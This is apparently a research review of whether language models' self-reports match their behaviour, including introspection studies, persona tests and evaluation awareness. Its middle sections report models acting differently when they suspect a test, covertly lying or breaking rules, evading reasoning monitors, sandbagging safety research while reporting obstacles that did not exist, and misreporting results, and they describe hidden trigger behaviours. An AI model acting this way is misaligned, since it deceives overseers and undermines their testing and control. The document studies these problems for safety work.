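Diagnosing a patient resembles inferring a genre from an opening sentence, because the condition is hidden and the case description is the evidence. Yamin and colleagues applied their test of stated beliefs to four diagnostic settings: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and the smaller Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per setting, with five repetitions.

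In all 16 combinations of model and setting, the model's decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer contained information about the patient that its stated probability lacked. This was still true after correcting the probabilities for being generally too high or too low. Yamin and colleagues measured how much the decision added by predicting each patient's condition from the stated probability alone and from the probability and decision together. Adding the decision cut the squared prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

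The strongest models left out little on average, but results differed widely between settings. For DeepSeek R1, including the decision improved predictions by 22% on heart disease but made them slightly worse on crying. For Llama 4 Scout, it improved predictions on diabetes by about 30%. A tester who had checked DeepSeek R1 only on the crying cases would have been too confident in its probabilities for heart disease.

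Some of the extra information may reflect only noise. If a model's stated probability varies between sessions, any second reading of its judgment will add information, even when both readings come from the same underlying belief.

The stated probabilities were related to the choices. In nine of the 16 combinations, the decisions clearly shifted with the stated probability in a way that a sensible decision-maker's could. Six more were consistent with this but didn't clearly show it, and only Llama 4 Scout on fever contradicted it. However, the probabilities often failed to add up when Yamin and colleagues split a question into parts, and the models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this test.

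These results suggest that a strong model's percentages for "news report" and "novel" could be a useful but incomplete summary of the information it uses. They don't show how much the percentages would leave out when the model continues a text. A diagnosis is an answer to a question, and the models were given the same case description when they stated a probability and when they decided. When a model continues the harbour sentence, it hasn't been asked what the text is, and its continuation may depend on cues that wouldn't affect its answer if it were asked.

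### Assigned characters

A tester can also put part of the situation into the prompt and see whether it affects the model's description of itself, its behaviour or both. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told 12 instruction-tuned models to play either an agreeable or a self-controlled character. The models then answered standard personality questionnaires and, after that, did a task on which people with the assigned trait tend to behave in a particular way.

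For the agreeable character, the task measured how readily a model gave way to a user. The model answered a moral dilemma, saw it again with an opposing opinion from the user, and was scored on whether it changed its answer. For the self-controlled character, the model played a card game that measures risk-taking. It decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties.

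Han and colleagues then tested whether the scores could predict if a model had received the character prompt. Self-reported agreeableness was a strong predictor, with a coefficient of 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the model had received the prompt by about 52. The coefficient for giving way to the user was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect, and it never rose above 0.32 across three ways of writing the prompt. Results for the self-controlled character were similar, with coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9 for the questionnaire and −0.14 to 0.20 for the card game.

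Self-reports also predicted behaviour poorly when the models had no special character to play. Han and colleagues looked for links between the models' questionnaire scores and their behaviour on five tasks. About 24% of the possible links were statistically reliable, and 52% of those ran in the direction known from research on people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only Qwen3-235B did clearly better than chance, at 82%. GPT-4o scored 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but the uncertainty ranges for both included 50%.

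The tuned models gave steadier answers to the questionnaire than their base versions, with about 40% less variation on the five main personality traits. In this study, steadier answers did not indicate that a model's self-description would predict its other behaviour, though they can make the description look well founded.

The word "illusion" in the study's title goes a little further than the evidence. An agreeable person may tend to give way in an argument, but a model playing an agreeable character could be warm to the user without changing its view of the dilemma. The test would count this as the character failing to affect behaviour. In the experiments that Andreas cites, introducing a careful "Professor Smith" in the prompt changed how often models answered truthfully, so a character can affect more than self-description. Han and colleagues also didn't test reasoning models, which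 write out their thinking before they answer.

A model filling in a questionnaire is also continuing a text, and the character clearly influenced its answers. But a model's description of its own temperament is a poor guide to how it will act when someone disagrees with it.

### Whether the model thinks it is being tested

For AI safety, the most worrying thing a model could infer about its situation is that someone is testing it. Developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. If the model behaves differently when it takes the prompt for a test, they may misjudge how it will behave in real use. Models often mention in their written reasoning, without being asked, that a prompt may be a test. Such a remark is a stated description of the prompt's purpose, with the advantage that no question has altered the context.

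Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI in a safety test and in comparable real use. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, and the test measured whether they respected warnings they came across. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test runs and in 5% to 24% of the real ones. Such a remark was therefore evidence that the prompt came from a test, though the models also made it in a fair number of real runs, where it was false.

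The models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points depending on the model. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, it succeeded 23% of the time. In those cases, the model may have mistaken the warning for a hidden instruction and ignored it.

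In those runs, "this is a test" was accurate but incomplete, because the effect of noticing the test depended on the purpose the model had inferred. Recording only whether the model had noticed the test would have combined two groups that behaved very differently. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models.

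#### Why a correlation isn't enough

Developers have usually worried about the opposite pattern, in which a model mentions a test and then behaves well. This pattern could arise even if thinking it was being watched had no effect on the model's behaviour. In an invented example, a developer runs a model 100 times in a crude, obviously artificial scenario and 100 times in a realistic one.

| Scenario | Runs that mention a test | Of these, good behaviour | Runs that don't | Of these, good behaviour |
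|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 80 | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| Realistic | 20 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| Both | 100 | 82 | 100 | 58 |

Over all runs, the model behaves well 82% of the time when it mentions a test and 58% of the time when it doesn't. Within each scenario, though, the remark makes no difference. The rate is 90% in the crude scenario and 50% in the realistic one, whether or not the model mentions a test. The overall gap arises because the crude scenario makes the model more likely to mention a test and also makes the wrong action more obvious, and so easier to avoid.

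Comparing runs of the same scenario would remove this problem but not all the others. A model that reasons for longer has more chances both to mention a test and to notice that an action is harmful. It may also choose the cautious action first and mention the test while justifying that choice. Mentioning a test may also be partly a habit. In a study of o3 and later models, OpenAI found that reasoning about grading and oversight became more common during some of the training that rewards models for solving tasks. The increase appeared in games as well as in safety tests. A phrase that becomes common in this way could appear in a model's reasoning without affecting what the model does next.

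The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes 2025 work by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, in which training cut o3's rate of covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules, from 13.0% to 0.4%. The same training made the models mention tests more explicitly. The improvement could have come from better values or from better recognition of tests, and we can't tell which from these two trends alone.

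#### Changing what the model has been told

The researchers in that study therefore edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested, and less common when they added such remarks. This is much better evidence of causation than a correlation. It shows that words in the reasoning affect the action, as other words in a prompt can. But an inserted remark could have that effect even if the model hadn't inferred that it was being tested, so the experiment doesn't establish that the original remarks reported an inference the model had already made.

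Hsu and Arnesen changed the prompt instead. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success in the test. Telling it the right objective improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong one made them worse. The first result supports their view that awareness of a test needn't change behaviour, but the models already mentioned being tested in most of these runs. By the logic of the substitution test, adding what a model has already inferred should make little difference, whether or not the inference affects its behaviour. Adding the same statement to realistic tasks, where the models seldom suspected a test, would be more informative.

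*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on Anthropic's models, using a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

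If Fable 5.2 had already been acting on that description in every run, the line would have changed nothing, so in many of the unlabelled runs it was probably not acting as if it had inferred a test of its conduct. The line names both a benchmark and what it measures, so it is unclear which part mattered. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that it could be the statement of what the benchmark measures. The small change in Fable 5.1 might mean that it had already inferred a test, or that being tested made no difference to its behaviour. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

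The same tests also showed that a model's statements can mislead someone checking its behaviour. An automatic grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. After reading what the model said about them, peralice at first suspected that the grader was faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

#### When the model doesn't mention it

A model may infer that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. If so, the runs that don't mention a test include some where the model silently suspected one. Comparing them with the runs that do mention a test could then understate any effect that suspecting a test has on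 behaviour.

Anthropic has tried to find evidence beyond a model's written reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that investigators used tools that read a model's internal state on transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge then scored the evidence. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for the earlier Opus 5.5, the judge connected a particular choice the model made with an internal sign that it took the situation for a test.

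This catches cases where the model never mentions a test, but cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. The scores also reflect a judge's view of what occurred together in a transcript, so they share some of the weaknesses of a correlation. To measure an effect, researchers would have to change the model's internal state, as some have done by removing representations of ideas such as "fake" and "fictional".

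A model's written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide to how it views its situation. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers commonly use one AI system to check another's actions and reasoning for signs of trouble. In the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some trials at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

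GPT-6 Astra changed its behaviour according to a task's apparent purpose without saying so. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, cites an OpenAI experiment with matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as work on making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the tasks presented as safety research and 16% on the others. In real safety work, researchers had seen it abandon working solutions and report obstacles that didn't exist. In most of those sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less.

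The reason is uncertain. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, sees no evidence of a strategy and thinks the model may have found the tasks suspicious but avoided refusing openly. The gap grew by half when the model was told to be careful, which fits that explanation. If he is right, Astra was responding to a guess about why someone wanted the work done, but its reasoning usually contained at most a brief ethical doubt.

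## How to tell a report from a plausible guess

A model's description can match its continuations because it draws on the state that produces them, or because the model made a sensible guess about the text that happened to fit. Comparing descriptions with behaviour can expose a wrong description, but it usually doesn't show which of these explains a match. Psychologists had the same problem when they asked people to explain their own choices.

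### Reasons that an observer would also give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

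In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later did a word-association task. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the rate of the answers they were meant to prompt, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers, and gave reasons such as liking the Tide box instead. Nisbett and Wilson also described the experiment to people who hadn't taken part and asked them how likely each pair was to have an effect. These observers' guesses correlated with the students' own reports, but neither group's answers tracked the real effects.

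Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked why they did something judge which causes are plausible, as an observer would, instead of looking back at their own thinking. These judgments are often right, so accuracy alone isn't evidence of introspection.

In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied details such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how five such details had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen the application estimated the same influences from one-line summaries. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94, and the observers' estimates at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers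 did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson propose that a report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than observers' estimates from a general description.

Each of those correlations is based on only five factors, and a later reanalysis of the experiment found evidence that the readers did have some access to their own thinking. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the same worry about tools that describe a network's internal states in words, and adds that people may be able to report information they used without knowing how they used it. The proposed standard still holds, because it doesn't assume that introspection always fails.

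### The same problem in a prompt

An observer is in an even stronger position with a prompt, because the harbour sentence contains all the evidence about its own origin and anyone can read it. A model that answers "probably a news report" may be drawing on the state that makes "Police said" a likely continuation, or it may equally have learned how people describe sentences that mention a clock time and missing property. Either way, it would give the same answer, and that answer would match the continuations equally well.

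A model with privileged access could do better than an outside reader, but one result cited in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is evidence against such access. Models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted other models', so their apparent introspection may have been general reasoning about how language models write.

Applying Nisbett and Wilson's standard to prompts means asking whether a model's description predicts its own continuations better than a similar model's description does.

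### The other-model control

Suppose a tester has 300 opening sentences and two models, A and B. For each sentence, the tester asks both models for the probability that it comes from a novel. The tester then estimates the weight that each model's continuations imply, using the mixture test. There are four correlations to compare:

| | A's continuations | B's continuations |
|---|---|---|
| A's descriptions | 0.60 | 0.57 |
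| B's descriptions | 0.58 | 0.55 |

A's descriptions predict A's continuations slightly better than B's descriptions do, which looks like self-knowledge. But A's descriptions also predict B's continuations better than B's own do. Model A is simply better at describing texts. Writing *r*ᵢⱼ for the correlation between *i*'s descriptions and *j*'s continuations, the average advantage of describing oneself is

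$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r_{AA} - r_{BA}) + (r_{BB} - r_{AB})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.02 - 0.02\big] = 0.$$

The best choice for B is a close relative of A, compared on texts that the two continue differently. If B was trained on very different text, it may infer a different situation from the harbour sentence, and A's descriptions will then fit A better than B even if A has no access to its internal state. If B is almost identical to A, their continuations will barely differ, so A's descriptions will fit both about equally well.

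Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran this kind of control on 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They built on Hu and Levy's comparison of asking a model about language with measuring its probabilities. In their first experiment, each item was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The direct measure was the difference between the log-probabilities a model gave to the two sentences. For the other measure, they asked the model eight questions, such as which sentence was better English, and used the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

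Most models scored well by both methods, so they had understood the questions. But the two methods often disagreed about particular pairs. Agreement between them was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of around 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if each method were right on 85% of pairs, they would agree on about 75% of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would raise that only to 81%.

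Even with low agreement, models could have a small advantage in describing themselves, so Song and colleagues compared every model's answers with every model's probabilities. They used the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed enough for an advantage to appear. A model's answers correlated with its own probabilities at no more than 0.25, and about as strongly with those of closely related models. Generally, the more similar two models' probabilities were, the better one model's answers predicted the other's probabilities. After accounting for that similarity, Song and colleagues found that models had no extra advantage in predicting themselves. Models from different families predicted each other slightly better than expected.

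A second experiment had models choose between two possible next words, a task closer to continuing a text than the earlier grammar test. The 4,000 items came from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. Song and colleagues again found no advantage for a model predicting itself, even among the largest models.

The most similar models in the study were copies of OLMo that differed only in their random starting values. Their sentence probabilities were so close that special access would have added little, which makes that comparison weak evidence on its own. Comparisons between less similar models don't have this problem. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger closed models might behave differently.

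Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did find an advantage. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Another model then tried to predict the first model's answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. With the explanations, the predictors avoided between 11% and 37% of the mistakes they made without them.

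To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The replacements still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what made an explanation useful was available to another model. The remaining advantage may not come from introspection. Two families can reach the same diagnosis while weighing symptoms differently, and each would then explain its own habits better by reasoning in its usual way. Testing closely related models, as Song and colleagues did, would help separate introspection from this effect of reasoning habits.

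### Descriptions of AI assistants in general

Models could also describe a typical AI assistant instead of themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine evaluations of behaviour, including bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. For example, they measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each exam subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated how well its predictions tracked the differences between subjects. They tested nine models from six companies, and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning.

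| Prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, shown its measured behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model about capable AI agents in general, shown the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, shown the exact test items (averaged) | 0.35 |

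Showing a model the test items helped, but asking it about itself rather than about AI agents in general didn't, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. The 0.35 overstates what any single other model could do, because averaging several answers removes some of their noise. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of the other models.

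Asking a model about itself did introduce a bias. On behaviours where a high rate is harmful, the rates models predicted for themselves from a description were 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. The largest models predicted AI behaviour somewhat better in some tests, but they were no better at identifying what was distinctive about their own behaviour.

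These results don't transfer directly to inferred situations. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a rate across many prompts may not be represented anywhere in the network while it processes a single one. The situation a model infers from the harbour sentence affects its next prediction, so it could be easier to report. The models also had a little information that the average behaviour of other models didn't capture, though this could reflect better reading of the test items. But the study suggests that a model asked how it reads a text may, by default, describe how AI models, or people, usually read such texts.

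### Models trained to describe themselves

The strongest evidence for self-knowledge comes from fine-tuned models, which researchers have trained further on a narrow task. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. Each model predicted its own answers better than a second model that had been trained on the same facts about the first. This is an other-model control, but Song and colleagues object that it doesn't account for how similar the two models are. The patterns in the first model's answers may have been harder for the second model to learn.

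Later results with this design disagree. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that trained models explained their own internal processes better than other models could, including more capable ones. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two models with about eight billion parameters to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on the models' own records, the training changed the models' behaviour, so their new self-descriptions partly fitted how they used to behave.

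Betley and colleagues trained models on a behaviour, such as writing insecure code, without training them to describe themselves. The models could then say that their code was insecure. Song and colleagues suggest that the original training text may already have linked such code with admissions that it was unsafe. If so, training on the code could have made the models more likely to give that description without examining their own behaviour.

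In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) designed an experiment in which a model could not get the answer from common sense or from associations of this kind. They invented 100 characters and gave each one random preferences, such as how much a character called Gregor Samsa cares about the noise and price of a washing machine. They trained a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters only on the characters' choices between products. They never showed it the preferences or trained it to report them. In separate sessions, they asked the model to state each character's preferences as numbers.

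After 1,000 steps of training, the preferences implied by the model's choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but its stated preferences correlated with those implied by its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The preferences were random, so another model could not have worked them out by reading the question. The later result is therefore good evidence that a network can describe something it has learned without being trained to describe it. The delay also shows that a model can learn to act on information well before it can report it. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to make the choices too, but never described them well when Atkinson and colleagues trained all the models' layers.

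Another approach is to add the reporting ability afterwards. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) worked with seven models with hidden behaviours, such as switching to French when a rare marker appeared in the prompt. Models rarely mention such behaviours when asked. For each model, the researchers trained a small add-on that keeps internal activity associated with the behaviour switched on while the model answers general questions about itself. With the add-on, all seven models reported their hidden behaviours at least some of the time.

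An earlier method used one add-on for every model, and its success rate ranged from 100% to zero. Where it failed completely, the models confidently described behaviours they didn't have in more than 95% of their answers. The new method about halved the rate of such false reports. It needs the data used to train the hidden behaviour, and its successes are harder to interpret because the add-on brings information from that data into the answer. Kutsyk and Zieliński reply that the reports also predicted broader misbehaviour that wasn't obvious from the data.

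These studies show that training can give a model some ability to describe itself. They provide less evidence about models without that training, which are the kind testers usually ask about the harbour sentence.

### Noticing an injected concept

Researchers can test models that weren't trained to report on themselves by giving them information that isn't in the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness*, Lindsey added the internal activity associated with a concept, such as "oceans", to a Claude model while it processed an unrelated prompt, so a reader who saw only the prompt could not have named the concept. The model had to say whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, production models never claimed to notice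 one.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Among coherent answers, Qwen reported an injection up to 54% of the time and Llama up to 32%, depending on where in the network the researchers injected the concept. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. But Qwen named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and Llama at most 13%.

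When Qwen named the wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partly recognised the concepts, their wrong answers should have been related to the correct ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detected something unusual and then made up what it was. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

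Whether models notice injected concepts at all is disputed. A second attempt with the same Llama model tried two concepts and required the model to stay coherent, notice the injection and name the concept. It never did all three in 400 trials. Injecting a concept can also make a model more likely to say yes to almost anything. In *Introspection or entropy?*, a study of 14 open models, injections made the models less sure of their answers to questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" Averaged over the models, answers to these questions shifted towards yes about as much as answers to the question about injected thoughts. When asked about a specific concept, the models shifted towards yes about as much when a different concept had been injected as when that one had. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also found a general bias towards yes in small models.

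Lederman and Mahowald found little sign that their larger models were generally biased towards yes. But at many points in the network, an injection made a model say yes about as often when they asked it whether another model had been injected as when they asked it about itself, which suggests a bias specific to that kind of prompt. At one of the better points, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still see evidence of some real detection.

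In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They removed the injection before asking about it, so that it could not directly distort the answer. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also contained a document explaining how a model might detect injections, these probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The model's internal states also distinguished many of the nine concepts from one another, though never cats or bread. A general bias towards yes would not easily explain these results. However, the same document made a Llama model with 70 billion parameters much worse at the task.

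Smaller models can contain information about a change to their internal activity without reporting it. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computation of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guessing, but in two of the models a simple classifier could detect the change from internal activity, with 75% and 96% accuracy. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* asked an easier question, at which of ten positions in the prompt a change had been injected, and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters all did better than chance. Because this isn't a yes-or-no question, a bias towards answering yes can't improve the score.

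The experiments suggest that some models can sometimes detect a disturbance in their own processing, and less often say what it is. But inferring a situation, such as treating the harbour sentence as news, is entirely normal internal activity, so an ability to notice anomalies would not help a model report it. The model would need to name the content, which is the part of the task the models did worst at.

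### Does it matter whether access is privileged?

Someone who only wants to predict a model's continuations might argue that the difference between a report and a guess doesn't matter, because the same network answers the question and continues the text. If it infers the same situation both times, its answer will reflect the inference that shapes its continuations, even without introspection.

The structure of these models supports the reply. The internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. So if the question comes after the text, and everything before the text is unchanged, the model's internal states across the harbour sentence are exactly the same whether it goes on to answer a question or write the next line. The reply also fits Song and colleagues' finding that one model's answers predict another's probabilities better when the two models are more alike.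 *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports a similar pattern.

But an answer can be unfaithful even when the reading is identical. In Song and colleagues' grammar experiment, the two methods agreed only weakly, though the same networks judged the same sentences both times. The reading contains many kinds of information, and an answer can use different parts of it than a continuation does. Atkinson and colleagues observed this in their networks. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the same character's choices. In each pair, one model described its preferences well and the other badly. They measured which parts of the added training mattered most for choosing and for describing. In the models that described themselves well, both tasks relied most on layer 38 of the network. In the others, describing still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most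 on layer 49.

Something similar could happen with the harbour sentence if the clock time directly affects the next line but the model's answer depends on how people usually describe such sentences.

The reply also fails in some more ordinary cases:

- **The text before the passage has changed.** A system instruction, a chat format or a question placed before the harbour sentence can change how the network reads it.
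- **The network is different.** An instruction-tuned model's description may not fit the continuations of its base model.
- **The question brings in other pressures.** An assistant may prefer an answer that sounds safe or modest, like the low rates of harmful behaviour in Blandfort and Pawar's study.
- **The model hasn't settled on a situation.** If its predictions are divided between a news report and a novel, the first sentence it writes may decide between them. A description given beforehand can only state the odds.

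So the reply is most convincing for familiar kinds of text, where most readers would agree and another model's description would serve nearly as well. A tester most needs a faithful answer when a model reacts to a cue that readers would overlook, but the reply is least convincing in those cases. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of other models, which correlated with it at 0.53. This suggests that running a few similar models on the same text may be more useful than asking the target model to describe itself.

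### Warning signs

A tester who can't run the full control can still look for signs that an answer is a guess.

**The answer changes with the prompt.** Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of question and background text, and Qwen's accuracy at detecting injections ranged from 50% (chance) to 84%. The best result came from a vague question placed after meaningless filler text. If a model calls the harbour sentence a news report after one such prompt and a memoir after another, at least one answer probably reflects the prompt more than the sentence.

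A model whose predictions are divided 70 to 30 between news and fiction may legitimately give different answers when asked repeatedly in the same words, and the proportions of those answers should roughly match its continuations. Consistency doesn't prove that an answer is faithful. Qwen's "apple" and the generic predictions in Blandfort and Pawar's study were both very consistent.

**The answer contains details that no cue supports.** Suppose a model says that the harbour sentence comes from a Cornish weekly paper in 1987, though the sentence mentions no place or year. These details could still be faithful, because models can use cues that people miss, as Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have done when it named Kelsey Piper from 125 words. The tester can check whether the continuations mention Cornish places more often than places in other counties, and whether the model gives the same answer for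 other sentences about harbours. If it says "Cornwall" every time, that is probably its default answer, like "apple". The false reports in Kutsyk and Zieliński's tests show that a confident tone doesn't make an answer reliable.

**One sign of a guess is that the answer doesn't change when the decisive cue is removed.** The tester has to find that cue by measuring its effect on the continuations, because the most plausible cue may not be the one that matters. In the stocking experiment, a researcher who changed only the fabric would have missed the effect of position. Suppose the harbour sentence was pasted with a line break after every few words, as in a narrow newspaper column, and that removing the breaks cuts the share of continuations that begin "Police said" from 60% to 20%. If the model still calls the text a news report and cites the clock time as its reason, its description omits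 the line breaks that were driving its predictions.

Mayne and colleagues give an example of an explanation that failed such a test. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on, killing four men, and making it swerve, killing four women. It let the car drive on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. About 7% of leading models' explanations misled all five predictors into getting the next case wrong.

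If a model's answer changes when the prompt is edited, the new answer may still be a guess that any reader could make from the edited text. A tester can give both versions of the prompt to a closely related model and compare how much each model's description changes. The most informative edits affect the two models' continuations differently. If each model's description matches its own continuations on those edits, a guess that both models could make from the text isn't enough to explain the match.

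## What happens when the inferred situation is changed inside the network

Researchers with access to a network's internal state can change what the network has computed from a prompt without changing the prompt itself. They can then find out whether the model's description of the situation and its continuation of the prompt depend on the same internal representation, which they can't do by comparing outputs alone.

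Suppose a model, when asked, calls the harbour sentence a news report, and also continues it with "Police said". A single internal representation of "news" may produce both the answer and the continuation, or they may have separate causes. A researcher could test this by replacing the representation of "news" with one of "novel" inside the network. If both the answer and the continuation change, they share that representation. If only the answer changes, the continuation relies on something else, and the two may not match on other texts. If neither changes, the researcher may have altered the wrong representation, or the network may hold the same information in several places.

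### Reading a layer with the Jacobian lens

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. The values at a given token and layer are called *activations*. At the first layer, they contain little more than the token's identity. After the last layer, multiplying them by a fixed matrix, *W_U*, gives a score for every possible next token. In between, they hold intermediate results that people can't read directly.

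*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the *Jacobian lens* to translate these intermediate results into words. It is the method behind the "WARNING" and "BUT" findings described earlier. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change in the activations would change the final activations, at the same token and at later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

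Here *h* with subscripts *ℓ* and *t* is the list of activations at layer *ℓ* and token *t*, and the fraction is a table of derivatives, with one entry for each pair of an earlier number and a final number. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over tokens and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. To read a layer, the researchers apply this average effect and then the network's usual last step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

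The function norm rescales the numbers as the network does before its last step, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens are a rough list of the words the activations tend to make the model output, now or later.

The averaging separates a concept from its use in one prompt. In a text about money, a representation of "Spanish" might affect the output only by making "peseta" more likely. Over many different texts, such particular effects largely cancel out, leaving the shared effect of making the word "Spanish" more likely.

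When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens shows mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the word the model is about to write in the last few.

Each classifier in the earlier sections, often called a *probe*, learns from labelled examples to detect one chosen property. The lens doesn't need labelled examples, but it can identify only concepts that can be written as a single token.

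### Swapping one concept for another

Each word in the lens corresponds to a direction among the activations. In a swap intervention, researchers measure how much of two such directions the activations contain, and exchange the two amounts. If *v_s* is the direction for the original concept and *v_t* the direction for its replacement, they form the matrix *V* = [*v_s* *v_t*] and calculate

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

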